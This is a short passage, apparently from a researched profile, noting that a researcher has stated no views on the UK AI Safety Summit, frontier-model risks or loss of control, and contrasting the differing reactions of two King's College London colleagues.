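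The article doesn't address the AI Safety Summit, the particular dangers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), or loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). Her 2024 journal article mentions the summit, but no statement of her views on frontier risks or loss of control has been found. She is not among the five researchers in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), and her views can't be inferred from her post at King's because those five differed a good deal. Peta Masters suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to keep themselves in charge, while Raquel Iniesta welcomed the agreement to test advanced models before release.
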